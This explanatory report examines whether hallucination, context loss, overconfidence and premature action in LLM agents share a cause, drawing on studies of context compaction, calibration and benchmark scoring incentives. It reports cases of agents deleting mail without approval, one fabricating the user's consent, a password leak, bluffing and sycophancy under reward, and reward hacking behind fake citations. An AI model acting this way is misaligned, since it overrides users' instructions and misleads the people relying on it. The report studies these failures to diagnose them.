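# Do hallucination, context loss, overconfidence and premature action in LLM agents share a cause?

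## The four failures and how they are told apart

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. It reads its situation, chooses an action such as a web search or a database query, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has something to return. These agents write software, answer customers and organize mailboxes, and some work unsupervised for hours on one task.

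Users of LLM agents repeatedly encounter four failures. Agents present made-up facts as real (hallucination), stop using things a user told them earlier (context loss), overestimate their chances of being right (overconfidence), and act before finding out what they needed to know (premature action). All four would look like carelessness in a human assistant, so it is easy to suspect a single cause. If there is one, changing it would repair all four failures, but if each has its own cause, a repair for one may do nothing for the rest. To find out, an observer first has to tell the failures apart in the record of what an agent did, which is harder than their separate names suggest.

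### The loop, the context and the harness

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software adds the user's request to a set of instructions and tool descriptions, then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

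The context is the text the model receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, conversation and tool results. If the model needs information that isn't in the context, it must fetch it with a tool, recall it from its parameters, or make it up. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and controls what stays in the context.

Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per query. Each query includes the history so far, so a long job fills the window. The usual remedy is compaction. When the history nears a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from there. The agent's own model usually writes the summary, which determines what is kept. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the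 summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

A summary is meant to leave things out, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model at any later step. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that no one can detect the error from the compacted context alone. A summary that has lost a rule looks the same as a summary of a task that never had the rule.

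Summaries drop some kinds of instruction more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long programming and research tasks inside one fixed harness. One of their benchmarks asks the agent to rebuild a program from its behaviour and sets three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were gone. In real sessions between programmers and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet the scores of the two models with the largest windows hardly changed, however early the harness compacted the context (a third, older model did score lower on one benchmark). Their explanation is that an agent can re-read its files from disk, whereas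 a rule the user typed once exists nowhere else. The rule-loss figures rest on two tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Still, a good benchmark score is clearly no evidence that an agent kept its instructions.

### One agent, four failures

Suppose a magazine publisher asks an agent to email a discount offer to every customer whose subscription has lapsed, but to show the publisher the list before sending anything. The agent has tools to query the customer database, describe the columns of its tables, read old campaigns and send email.

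The agent reads forty old campaigns to match their tone. The history outgrows the context window, so the harness compacts it into a summary. The summary records the task, the finished draft and the next step, which is to build the list and send, but it omits the request to see the list first. The agent then writes that the customer table has a column named `lapsed_on` and uses it to select recipients. The table has no such column; it records the date up to which each customer has paid. The agent never calls the tool that describes the table, and the mail tool in this example returns no error because it ignores any filter it cannot match. The agent reports that it is 95% certain of the list, though only 60% of the lists it builds in similar jobs are right, and it sends the mail.

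The invented column is the hallucination, which here means content or a premise that the agent presents as fact but that neither the world nor the context supports. If the table had happened to contain a `lapsed_on` column, the same guess would have been true and would not count as a hallucination, though guessing would still have been a poor way to work.

Context loss is an agent's failure to use relevant information it received earlier. The information may have left the context, as the rule about the list did, or it may still be there but have no effect on what the model writes. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for a related weakness, in which models recall information in the context window less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

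Overconfidence is stated or implied confidence that exceeds the actual success rate, as when an agent is 95% confident but succeeds 60% of the time. Most agents never state a percentage, but their actions can imply confidence. An agent that sends an email it cannot unsend, without expressing any doubt, behaves as a confident agent would.

Premature action is acting or answering before obtaining information that the agent needed and could have obtained. If the agent had had no tool to describe the table and no user to ask, sending would have been a gamble, perhaps a bad one, but not premature, because the agent had no way to get the missing information. Here it could have checked the table. It could also have abstained, which means declining to act or saying that it did not know.

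*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework that describes AI systems in the terms of cognitive science, distinguishes monitoring from control, which helps separate overconfidence from premature action. Monitoring includes estimating how likely an action is to succeed, and control is using such estimates to adjust what one does. An agent that gives a 60% chance of success and sends the mail anyway has monitored well but failed to act on its estimate. An agent can also be overconfident without being premature, for example if it puts its chance of success at 95% but still reads the table description out of habit. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) allow for the first case, in which a system may recognise its uncertainty and still release an answer that it should have checked or withheld.

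### Calibration and discrimination

"95% certain, 60% right" describes the gap between a model's average confidence and its average accuracy. It doesn't show whether the model is more confident in the cases where it is more likely to be right.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. A perfectly calibrated agent satisfies P(right | stated confidence = p) = p for every value of p that it uses. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that a model can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination if it attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. If the email agent builds 100 lists, gets 60 right and reports 60% confidence each time,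 its confidence doesn't help a manager identify which 40 lists to stop.

The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The 60 right lists and 40 wrong ones make 2,400 pairs, all of them ties, so the score is 0.5, no better than chance.

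If the agent instead reports 99% on each right list and 90% on each wrong one, every right list ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Its average confidence is a little over 95%, so it is as overconfident as it was in the original story. Yet a harness that blocked every send below 95% would stop all 40 bad lists and let through all 60 good ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a pair of two-answer examples to show that neither property implies the other.

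A model's confidence figures can look reasonable yet carry almost no information about whether a particular judgement is correct. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports 17,420 judgements that 13 models made about answers, with the confidence of each. On average, the models were only 0.005 more confident in their correct judgements than in their incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, they were more confident when wrong. Many of these models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the gap may not be the same for the strongest agents.

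*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) stresses that calibration also depends on which questions the tester picks. Suppose half of the publisher's databases are tidy, with lists right 90% of the time, and half are messy, with lists right 30% of the time. The agent that always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is 30 points underconfident on the tidy databases and 30 points overconfident on the messy ones. A claim that an agent is overconfident should therefore specify the tasks.

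### A test for each failure

The same wrong answer can come from distinct failures, as Yu and colleagues put it, and each may call for a different repair. That suggests identifying the failure by testing which repair corrects it. A researcher could rewind the email agent to the moment before it sends, change one thing and let it continue, then repeat this many times, because the same context can lead to different outputs. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for agent hallucinations, provides essentially the setup this requires. It freezes an agent's state just before a decision and prompts the model only for its next action.

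For context loss, the change is to restate the instruction. A real accident prompted someone to run nearly this experiment. Fortune (2026) reported in February that an agent had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, despite an instruction to ask first. Yue explained, in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that the routine had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real one "was too huge and triggered compaction", which lost the instruction.

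Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with 460 emails and an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. The user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary. The researchers continued the session from 20 such summaries with five different neutral prompts each, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 continuations. The agent never deleted mail before compaction, but it did in 30 of the 100 continuations. When the researchers repeated the user's instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, the number fell to 13.

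The lost instruction therefore accounts for a good part of the trouble, but not all of it. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it kept the rule (8%), although those 25 sessions come from only five summaries. The other 47 sessions that lost the rule deleted nothing. The 13 sessions that went wrong with the rule restated may be partly explained by compaction changing instructions as well as omitting them. In the session that Wang and colleagues print as an example, the summary had turned "suggest what to delete" into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam, and restating the rule does not remove that task from the summary.

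The test is also biased, because a restated rule is at the end of the context. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models follow instructions more reliably when the query comes soon after them. Restating a rule may therefore raise compliance somewhat above its level before the loss.

Checking the database shows that the agent hallucinated `lapsed_on`, because no such column exists. To find out what kind of hallucination it was, the tester pastes the real column names into the context. If the agent now selects by the date up to which each customer has paid, it had been filling a gap in its information. If it still writes `lapsed_on`, missing information was not the problem, and more lookups will not fix it.

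A single run can't establish overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated agent that states 95% confidence fails one time in twenty. The test is to compare stated confidence with the success rate over repeated runs. Twenty runs can be enough. If the true success rate were 95%, eight or more bad lists out of twenty would occur about three times in a million. Testers also need to watch how they word the question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's. Asking the email agent about "your list" and about "my list" could therefore give two different measurements of the same list.

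A tester can detect premature action by checking the log for a lookup that was available and relevant to the decision but that the agent skipped. In the story, the agent skipped two, the table description and the question to the user. This test applies whether or not the final list was right. In *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark of 3,414 questions in Chinese law, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that on average 37% of the runs with a correct final answer still contained at least one procedural fault, which a tester who scores only outcomes would miss.

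Their list of faults includes "premature closure", which they define differently from this report. An agent commits to an answer when it settles on it and stops revising. Premature closure means committing before processing enough of the information, and then reasoning only to justify the choice. In the benchmark's example, an agent picks the criminal charge before it has read all the facts, then cites only the statutes that fit. Zhou and colleagues apply the label only if, after committing, the agent gives no real consideration to alternatives or counterexamples and its reasoning shows no balanced analysis of the competing answers. An agent that states its conclusion first and then supports it fully does not get the label.

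That legal agent may have had every fact it needed in its context, in which case it skipped no lookup and its failure was premature closure without premature action. An agent that carefully weighs three candidate columns but sends the mail without opening the table shows premature action without premature closure. The publisher's agent arguably shows both.

### How one act earns two labels, and how definitions merge failures

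In one of the 13 sessions that went wrong with the rule restated, the inbox agent wrote a sentence that read like the user's approval, and then deleted an email. The invented approval was a hallucination because it was a premise without support. The deletion was also premature action, because the agent could have waited for the answer it needed. Both labels also pass their tests, since a line stating that the user had not replied might well have prevented the deletion, and the skipped wait is visible in the log. In another of the 13 sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, deleting eight emails. That was premature action without an invented approval.

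Labels such as "hallucination" and "premature action" describe what an agent does, so applying two of them to the same act does not show whether the act came from two separate defects or a shared one.

A broad definition of hallucination can make the failures look more alike. Zhang and colleagues define hallucination in agents as any action unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the interaction, or what the agent currently observes. Sending mail in defiance of the instruction "show me the list first" would count, even if every word the agent wrote was true. But they separate hallucinated actions from merely wrong ones, and they list the loss of history through a limited context window among the sources of wrong actions. The same email from the publisher's agent to customers is therefore a hallucination if the rule is still in the agent's context when it sends the mail, and an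 ordinary error if compaction has removed the rule.

*LexAgentHallu* uses "hallucination" more broadly. Its 27 types include premature closure and "memory hallucination", which covers forgetting the user's original request. They also include, under tool-call errors, leaving out a necessary call, which is more or less the skipped lookup. The term therefore covers three of the four failures. The best system in the study had at least one "hallucination" in 89% of its runs, but that figure reflects the broad definition and the selection of hard questions, so it is a poor measure of how often the agents invented anything. Some writers, including Yona and colleagues, define hallucination as confident error, which makes overconfidence part of the definition.

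Under these usages combined, all four failures count as hallucination, but only because of how the word is defined, not because an experiment has linked them. A broad category is fine for counting everything that can go wrong in a law office. It is misleading when somebody measures "hallucination" with one benchmark and premature action with another, then reports that the two go together. If the hallucination score already includes skipped lookups, some of the correlation comes from the overlap in definitions.

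### Four causal patterns

The failures could arise in four ways. They may have a common cause, where one factor produces several failures and changing it changes all of them. They may form a chain, where one failure causes the next. They may have separate causes. Or they may all depend on general ability, with weaker models doing everything worse. Each possibility predicts something different about repairs.

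| Pattern | Effect of repairing one failure on the others | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | None, unless the repair reaches the shared factor | All four rise and fall together wherever that factor varies |
| Chain | Repairing an early failure reduces later ones; repairing a late one leaves the earlier ones alone | A regular order within each run |
| Separate causes | None | For a given model and task, the failures coincide about as often as chance predicts |
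| General ability | None from a narrow repair; a stronger model improves on everything | Unrelated mistakes, in arithmetic for example, decline as well; the link fades among equally able models |

The first row is easy to misread, because a repair that fixes only one failure is not evidence against a common cause. If the common cause is training that rewards finished jobs, pasting the column names into the context would stop the agent from inventing a column, but the 95% claim and the hasty send would remain because the reward is unchanged. The informative experiment changes the suspected cause itself, by retraining the agent so that a well-placed question earns as much reward as a finished job. The database tools and the compaction stay the same, and the test is whether all four failures decline.

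Chains are the easiest pattern to demonstrate. The inbox experiment shows one link directly, since restoring the lost rule cut unapproved deletions by more than half. *MIRAGE-Bench* contains a longer example. An agent in a simulated office has to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After messaging Mike, it makes an invalid click, and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent proceeds as if it had switched to Mark's chat and sends Mark's password to Mike. Zhang and colleagues attribute the invalid click to limited knowledge of how web pages work. So a gap in skill led to a false premise, which led to a leak. Teaching the agent to click correctly would have prevented this leak. Teaching it to read the name at the top of the window would have too, but it would not have fixed the invalid click.

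Separate causes and general ability cause most of the trouble when the evidence consists of failures observed side by side. *LexAgentHallu* reports how often pairs of errors share a run, using a ratio known as lift:

Lift(s, t) = P(s and t) / (P(s) × P(t))

A value of 1 means that errors s and t coincide as often as they would by chance. The highest value the study reports between different groups of errors is 7.07, for confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up schools of legal doctrine. Zhou and colleagues infer that both errors stem from a common earlier failure.

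That inference is weaker than the number makes it seem, because pooling runs across different agents or questions can raise the lift even when the errors are unconnected. For example, one agent might make each of two errors in half of its runs and another might make each in a tenth, with no connection between the errors in either agent. If equal numbers of their runs are pooled, each error appears in 30% of them. Both would then appear together in 9% of runs by chance, but the actual share is 13%. The lift of 1.44 comes entirely from mixing a weak agent with a strong one. Differences between questions can raise the lift much further. If two unconnected errors are both possible in the same seventh of the questions and nowhere else, the lift is 7. The study computes its figures over all runs, from systems of differing strength on questions of differing kinds, so both effects may have raised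 them.

It also contains a hint that ability affects both kinds of failure. In a family of legal agents with three sizes, the share of runs with a procedural fault fell from 61.4% for the smallest to 60.0% for the middle one and 58.0% for the largest. The share with an error about the law fell from 92.2% to 91.2% to 90.9%. These drops are small, but greater ability could explain both without any special link between the two kinds of failure.

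The remedy, which Yu and colleagues urge on the whole literature, is to run controlled experiments that change one factor at a time and so can test its effect. Comparing finished systems shows only the combined effect of all their differences, and sorting runs after the fact shows only association.

The patterns can mix. Nothing stops a common cause from making an agent hasty while compaction, on its own account, sets off a chain.

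### Causes at different levels

We can explain in three ways why the publisher's agent sent the mail without showing the list. The first is about the harness, where the summary left out the rule. The second is about the inside of the model, whose computation favoured calling the mail tool over asking a question, given the context it had. The third is about training, which had rewarded finished jobs. All three can be true at once, so establishing one does not refute the others.

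In compaction, the harness requests the summary but a language model writes it, so what survives depends on that model's judgement, as Salle and colleagues note. According to Wang and colleagues, the models that do this favour objectives, working state and next steps, which keep the task moving. If they acquired that preference in training, then a harness fault in compaction is also partly a training fault.

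A repair can still work at one level alone. The same researchers added a small second model that reads each user message, copies any standing rule into a separate list, and attaches the list to every summary. Over 90% of the rules then survived. In multiple-choice tests of whether the main model would obey them, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance for two options, to between 93% and 96% without any retraining. This is good news for the publisher, but it doesn't settle the question about training, because a harness can compensate for a bad habit learned in training as well as for a rule missing from the summary.

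Yu and colleagues grade the evidence for five proposed mechanisms. These mechanisms also operate at different levels, so strong evidence for one does not count against the others. Several compatible studies support a claim about training, that rewards favour answering over abstaining. Several also support a claim about the model in use, that uncertainty signals change what a system does, though this support may not carry over to new settings. Yu and colleagues find limited or mixed support for the idea that relevant-looking text outweighs evidence. They find direct evidence for a claim about the loop and its memory, that agents reuse earlier errors. This evidence comes from a single experiment in which the researchers planted forged reasoning in an agent's memory.

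Two explanations conflict when they predict different results from the same change, or when one requires something that the other rules out. A model cannot override a rule that is not in its context. The summary had lost the rule in 28 of the 30 inbox sessions with deletions, so old habits outweighing an instruction in the context cannot explain those deletions. That explanation remains possible for the other two sessions, and for the 13 sessions in which the rule was back in the context and the agent deleted mail anyway.

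## The view that training and scoring reward answering over pausing

The training explanation of the publisher's email has the most developed theory. On this view, agents guess, sound sure and act early because training and the tests developers use to compare models give points for finished answers and none for holding back. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the strongest case for it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

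Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to turn the resulting base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the text were true, and that right-or-wrong scoring then makes them harder to remove in post-training. Only the post-training claim concerns incentives, because the pretraining claim is statistical and would hold even if nobody ever scored a model.

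### How generating true statements reduces to recognising them

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never says anything false, and neither does one that only recites sentences from error-free training text. A proof that models err therefore has to be limited to certain models. Kalai and colleagues limit theirs to models that reproduce the overall statistics of their training text, which is the aim of pretraining.

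They compare writing with a simpler test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are true statements from the training text, and the other half are picked at random from the plausible false statements. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can be used to take the test by accepting statements with a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting the rest, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. A model that does badly on this test must also write falsehoods.

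The model gives each false statement that the test-taker accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so if the test-taker accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model writes falsehoods more than a tenth of the time. If the test-taker rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text, a model that reproduces the statistics of the text also puts about 30% of its own output below the cutoff. True statements can account for little of that output, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest is falsehoods.

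Adding the two effects gives a lower bound on errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and |V|/|E| accounts for those that fall below the cutoff. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it.

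Take the bound for a question about one person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information about the person, trained on text in which people always answer such questions, gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the test-taker rejects every date, including the true ones, and its misclassification rate is 50%. Because the model puts no response above the cutoff, such responses make up none of the text or the output, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

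The bound allows a model that always says "I don't know" to make no errors. All of that model's output lies above the cutoff, where the training text has nothing, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. But the model imitates the training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A database of answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it were programmed to say "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer.

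Pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the real text. If δ were large, training could still lower the loss by multiplying every probability above the cutoff by the same factor and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since it compares the model with the text at one cutoff only. It also concerns the probabilities the model gives to text, which can differ from the confidence an agent states in words.

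### Why birthdays that appear once predict errors

Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to facts, such as birthdays, that can't be predicted from other examples. Their rule of thumb uses the singleton rate, the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

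The rule uses the birthdays a model saw only once in training to estimate how common unseen birthdays are. The unseen ones cause the errors, since a model may well memorise a birthday it saw once. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, roughly one in five of the next birds should belong to a new species. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many questions are likely to be about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all. A model that answers those questions as readily as people answer questions in its training text will invent dates.

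The exact theorem subtracts more than the rule of thumb suggests. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For birthdays and a perfectly calibrated model, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8% if N is one million, but about 18% if N is 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get by with an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

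The column name the agent invented for the publisher's database fits this theorem only loosely. The agent had never seen the database, but column names follow programmers' conventions, so `lapsed_on` was a better guess than a random date. Other errors involve no missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. They attribute the letter-counting error to a poor model for the task, a problem that more training text would not necessarily fix.

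### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing optimal

The bound does not explain why hallucinations survive post-training, when developers could teach a model to decline to answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it made up three dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues base their explanation on scoring. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores better on average however small p is. They state that declining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the model believes about which answer the grader will accept.

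Even when a system can search, a right-or-wrong grader still rewards guessing if the search turns up nothing decisive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites error rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which query a database of case law before they answer. Systems with access to sources can therefore still make things up, though these error rates don't show whether scoring is the cause.

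Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, a test of programming agents in which a change to a program either passes its tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, asks a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but even there an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that is partly made up. Right-or-wrong grading also treats stopping to ask for clarification as a failure, which matters more for agents than for models answering quiz questions.

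OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is therefore two percentage points more accurate. If each right answer earned one point and each error lost just a twentieth of a point, the newer model would score higher. If each error lost a full point, even the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions, which is worse than the zero it would get by declining them all.

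That comparison shows how a scoreboard can favour the model that invents more. It doesn't show that scoring caused the invention, because the two models differ in many ways besides how readily they guess. Publishing a score doesn't change a model, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Scoring would act through developers, who may train on tasks graded the same way or release whichever version scores best. This is plausible, but the mathematical argument assumes it, and Kalai and colleagues do not measure it.

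### Stating the penalty in the question

A penalty for wrong answers removes the advantage of guessing. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose k points, and declining earn 0. Answering with confidence p is worth

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

on average, which is above zero when p exceeds k/(k + 1). With k = 0 any chance of being right justifies an answer. With k = 1 the model should be more than 50% confident, and with k = 4 more than 80%.

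Old exams with negative marking worked this way. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the rule. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and that the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t), which is the value of k that makes t the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) The proposal is known as an open rubric because the model sees the scoring rule before it answers.

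They would add the rubric to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, rather than build another hallucination test, because one test that rewards caution has little effect while dozens of better-known ones punish it. Stating the rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one each win under some penalties, so their ranking depends on which penalty the tester chose. If the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise decline. A tester can check whether a model follows this policy by raising the threshold in steps and measuring how the rates of right and wrong answers change, without asking the model for a percentage.

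The case study in the *Nature* version puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models under different instructions about abstaining, according to the notes to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. Each model stays the same while its instructions vary, so the experiment can show how far a stated rule changes the behaviour of a finished model. It does not test whether training on such a rule would make models more careful, which is what the common-cause claim depends on.

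A penalty also works only through the model's confidence. The publisher's agent estimated a 95% chance that its list was right. With k = 4, it would expect to gain 0.75 points by sending, but since only 60% of its lists are right, it would lose an average of one point per list. It would keep sending until k reached 19. An open rubric can stop an agent that gives its guess a low probability of being right, but an overconfident agent will follow the same rule and send the mail.

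### From answering to acting

Kalai and colleagues consider a choice between answering and declining. An agent can usually also look something up first. The following extension to lookups is this report's own illustration, not taken from the works cited.

Suppose a lookup costs c points in time or effort and raises the chance of being right from p to p′. Acting now is worth (1 + k)p − k. Looking up and then acting is worth (1 + k)p′ − k − c. The lookup is the better choice of the two if

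(1 + k)(p′ − p) > c

Suppose the publisher's agent has a 60% chance of producing a correct list if it answers now and a 90% chance if it reads the table description first, but reading the description lowers its score by 0.35 points.

| Penalty k | Act now | Look up, then act | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | Act now |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | Look up |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.15 | 0 | Look up |
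| 9 | −3.00 | −0.35 | 0 | Decline |

With no penalty for errors, premature action is the rational policy. The agent skips a lookup that would have cut its error rate from 40% to 10%, because the grader values the improvement at 0.30 and the lookup costs 0.35. A penalty of one sixth of a point is already enough to make the two choices equal. Above 5.5 even the improved list is too risky, and the agent should leave the mail unsent. (The sums assume that it acts whatever the lookup reveals. If it could still decline afterwards, looking up would be worth at least as much.)

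Declining and looking something up also have different effects in the formula. Under right-or-wrong grading, declining never raises the expected score, but a lookup does whenever the improved chance of success outweighs any penalty for making it. Even under grading this crude, an agent should therefore learn to read a table description that takes one quick tool call. For the scoring view to explain why an agent skips it, something in training must have discouraged lookups, such as a limit on steps or a bonus for speed. The scoring view more clearly explains why an agent doesn't ask the user. If a question ends the run and earns nothing, asking forfeits whatever the agent could have scored on the task, so an agent trained that way would learn not to ask.

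Overconfidence also distorts this choice. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 95% believes that even a perfect lookup could add only 5 percentage points. At k = 4, it would value that gain at 0.25, less than the 0.35 it would lose by doing the lookup, so it would act at once. A trainer who set the right penalty but didn't correct the agent's overconfidence could therefore still get a hasty agent.

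### When bluffing survives although truth pays better

Kalai and colleagues' argument does not depend on the model having mistaken beliefs, because a model that understood the scoring perfectly would still guess. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which telling the truth earns more approval than bluffing, but the model bluffs anyway. It uses a theory from economics about agents that act sensibly on a misspecified model of the world, one that cannot match reality whatever the agent learns.

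In their account of hallucination, the model chooses between a truthful answer and a fluent falsehood. A reward model, which is a program that scores answers during training, approves of the truth with probability p_T and of the falsehood with probability p_F. The learner's picture of this has a single dial, θ. It believes that fluent falsehoods win approval with probability θ and truthful answers with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot conceive that both might do well. Whatever mixture of answers it gives, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

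θ = (share of falsehoods) × p_F + (share of truths) × (1 − p_T)

and it prefers falsehoods when θ is above 0.5.

Suppose the truth wins approval 90% of the time (p_T = 0.9) and a bluff 70% of the time (p_F = 0.7). A learner that always tells the truth arrives at θ = 0.1 and stays truthful. One that always bluffs arrives at θ = 0.7, infers that the truth would win approval only 30% of the time, and keeps bluffing. Because it never tries the truth, it never discovers that the actual rate is 90%. The tipping point between these outcomes is bluffing two thirds of the time. Pursuing fluency as a proxy for quality is therefore rational for the bluffing learner, because the evidence it gathers keeps supporting that choice.

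Telling the truth is the only stable outcome if the grader approves true answers more than half the time (p_T > 0.5) and bluffs less than half the time (p_F < 0.5). A learner that knew both rates accurately would need only p_T > p_F. If the model is right, rewarding honesty more often than bluffing is not enough, because bluffs must also fail more often than they succeed. If the grader usually disapproves of both, the learner keeps switching between them.

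This argument depends on the single dial, which Xu and colleagues assume without showing that language models have one. Their experiment tests a related case with the same mathematics, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's factual error. They had six models choose between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and varied the probability that each choice would win approval across a 10-by-10 grid. They ran each setting for 50 steps from ten random starts. The models mostly corrected the user where the theory predicts that honesty is the only stable outcome. Their behavior varied widely from run to run where both choices usually won approval, and they switched between the choices most often where both usually failed.

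The match is good, but the models' parameters never changed. The models learned only from a record of their ten latest choices and rewards in their context. The experiment therefore shows how already trained models react to recent feedback, and it gives no direct evidence on how reward training produces hallucination.

### Fake citations as a test of incentive against inability

A model may invent a reference because it cannot recall a real one, or because its training rewarded answers that look well sourced. In a preregistered study published in 2026, Naboulsi tried to distinguish these explanations, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before putting questions to any model. The study tested whether the cause was reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

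The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, and are split equally into known-real, obscure-but-real and unanswerable questions. Known-real questions have well-known citations. Obscure-but-real questions have a citation that few people have ever cited, so a model has probably not memorised it. Unanswerable questions have no correct citation, which Naboulsi confirmed by checking several databases. If a model's only problem is that it cannot retrieve a reference, it should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it cannot produce a correct citation for either. Naboulsi predicted that if incentives contributed to fabrication, post-training would increase it most on the obscure questions.

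The study tested twelve openly available models from three families, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. It tested each family's model at four stages: the base model, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and in its final form. None of the models could search. The study measured the share of responses with at least one fabricated citation, as judged by database checks and a language model with web access.

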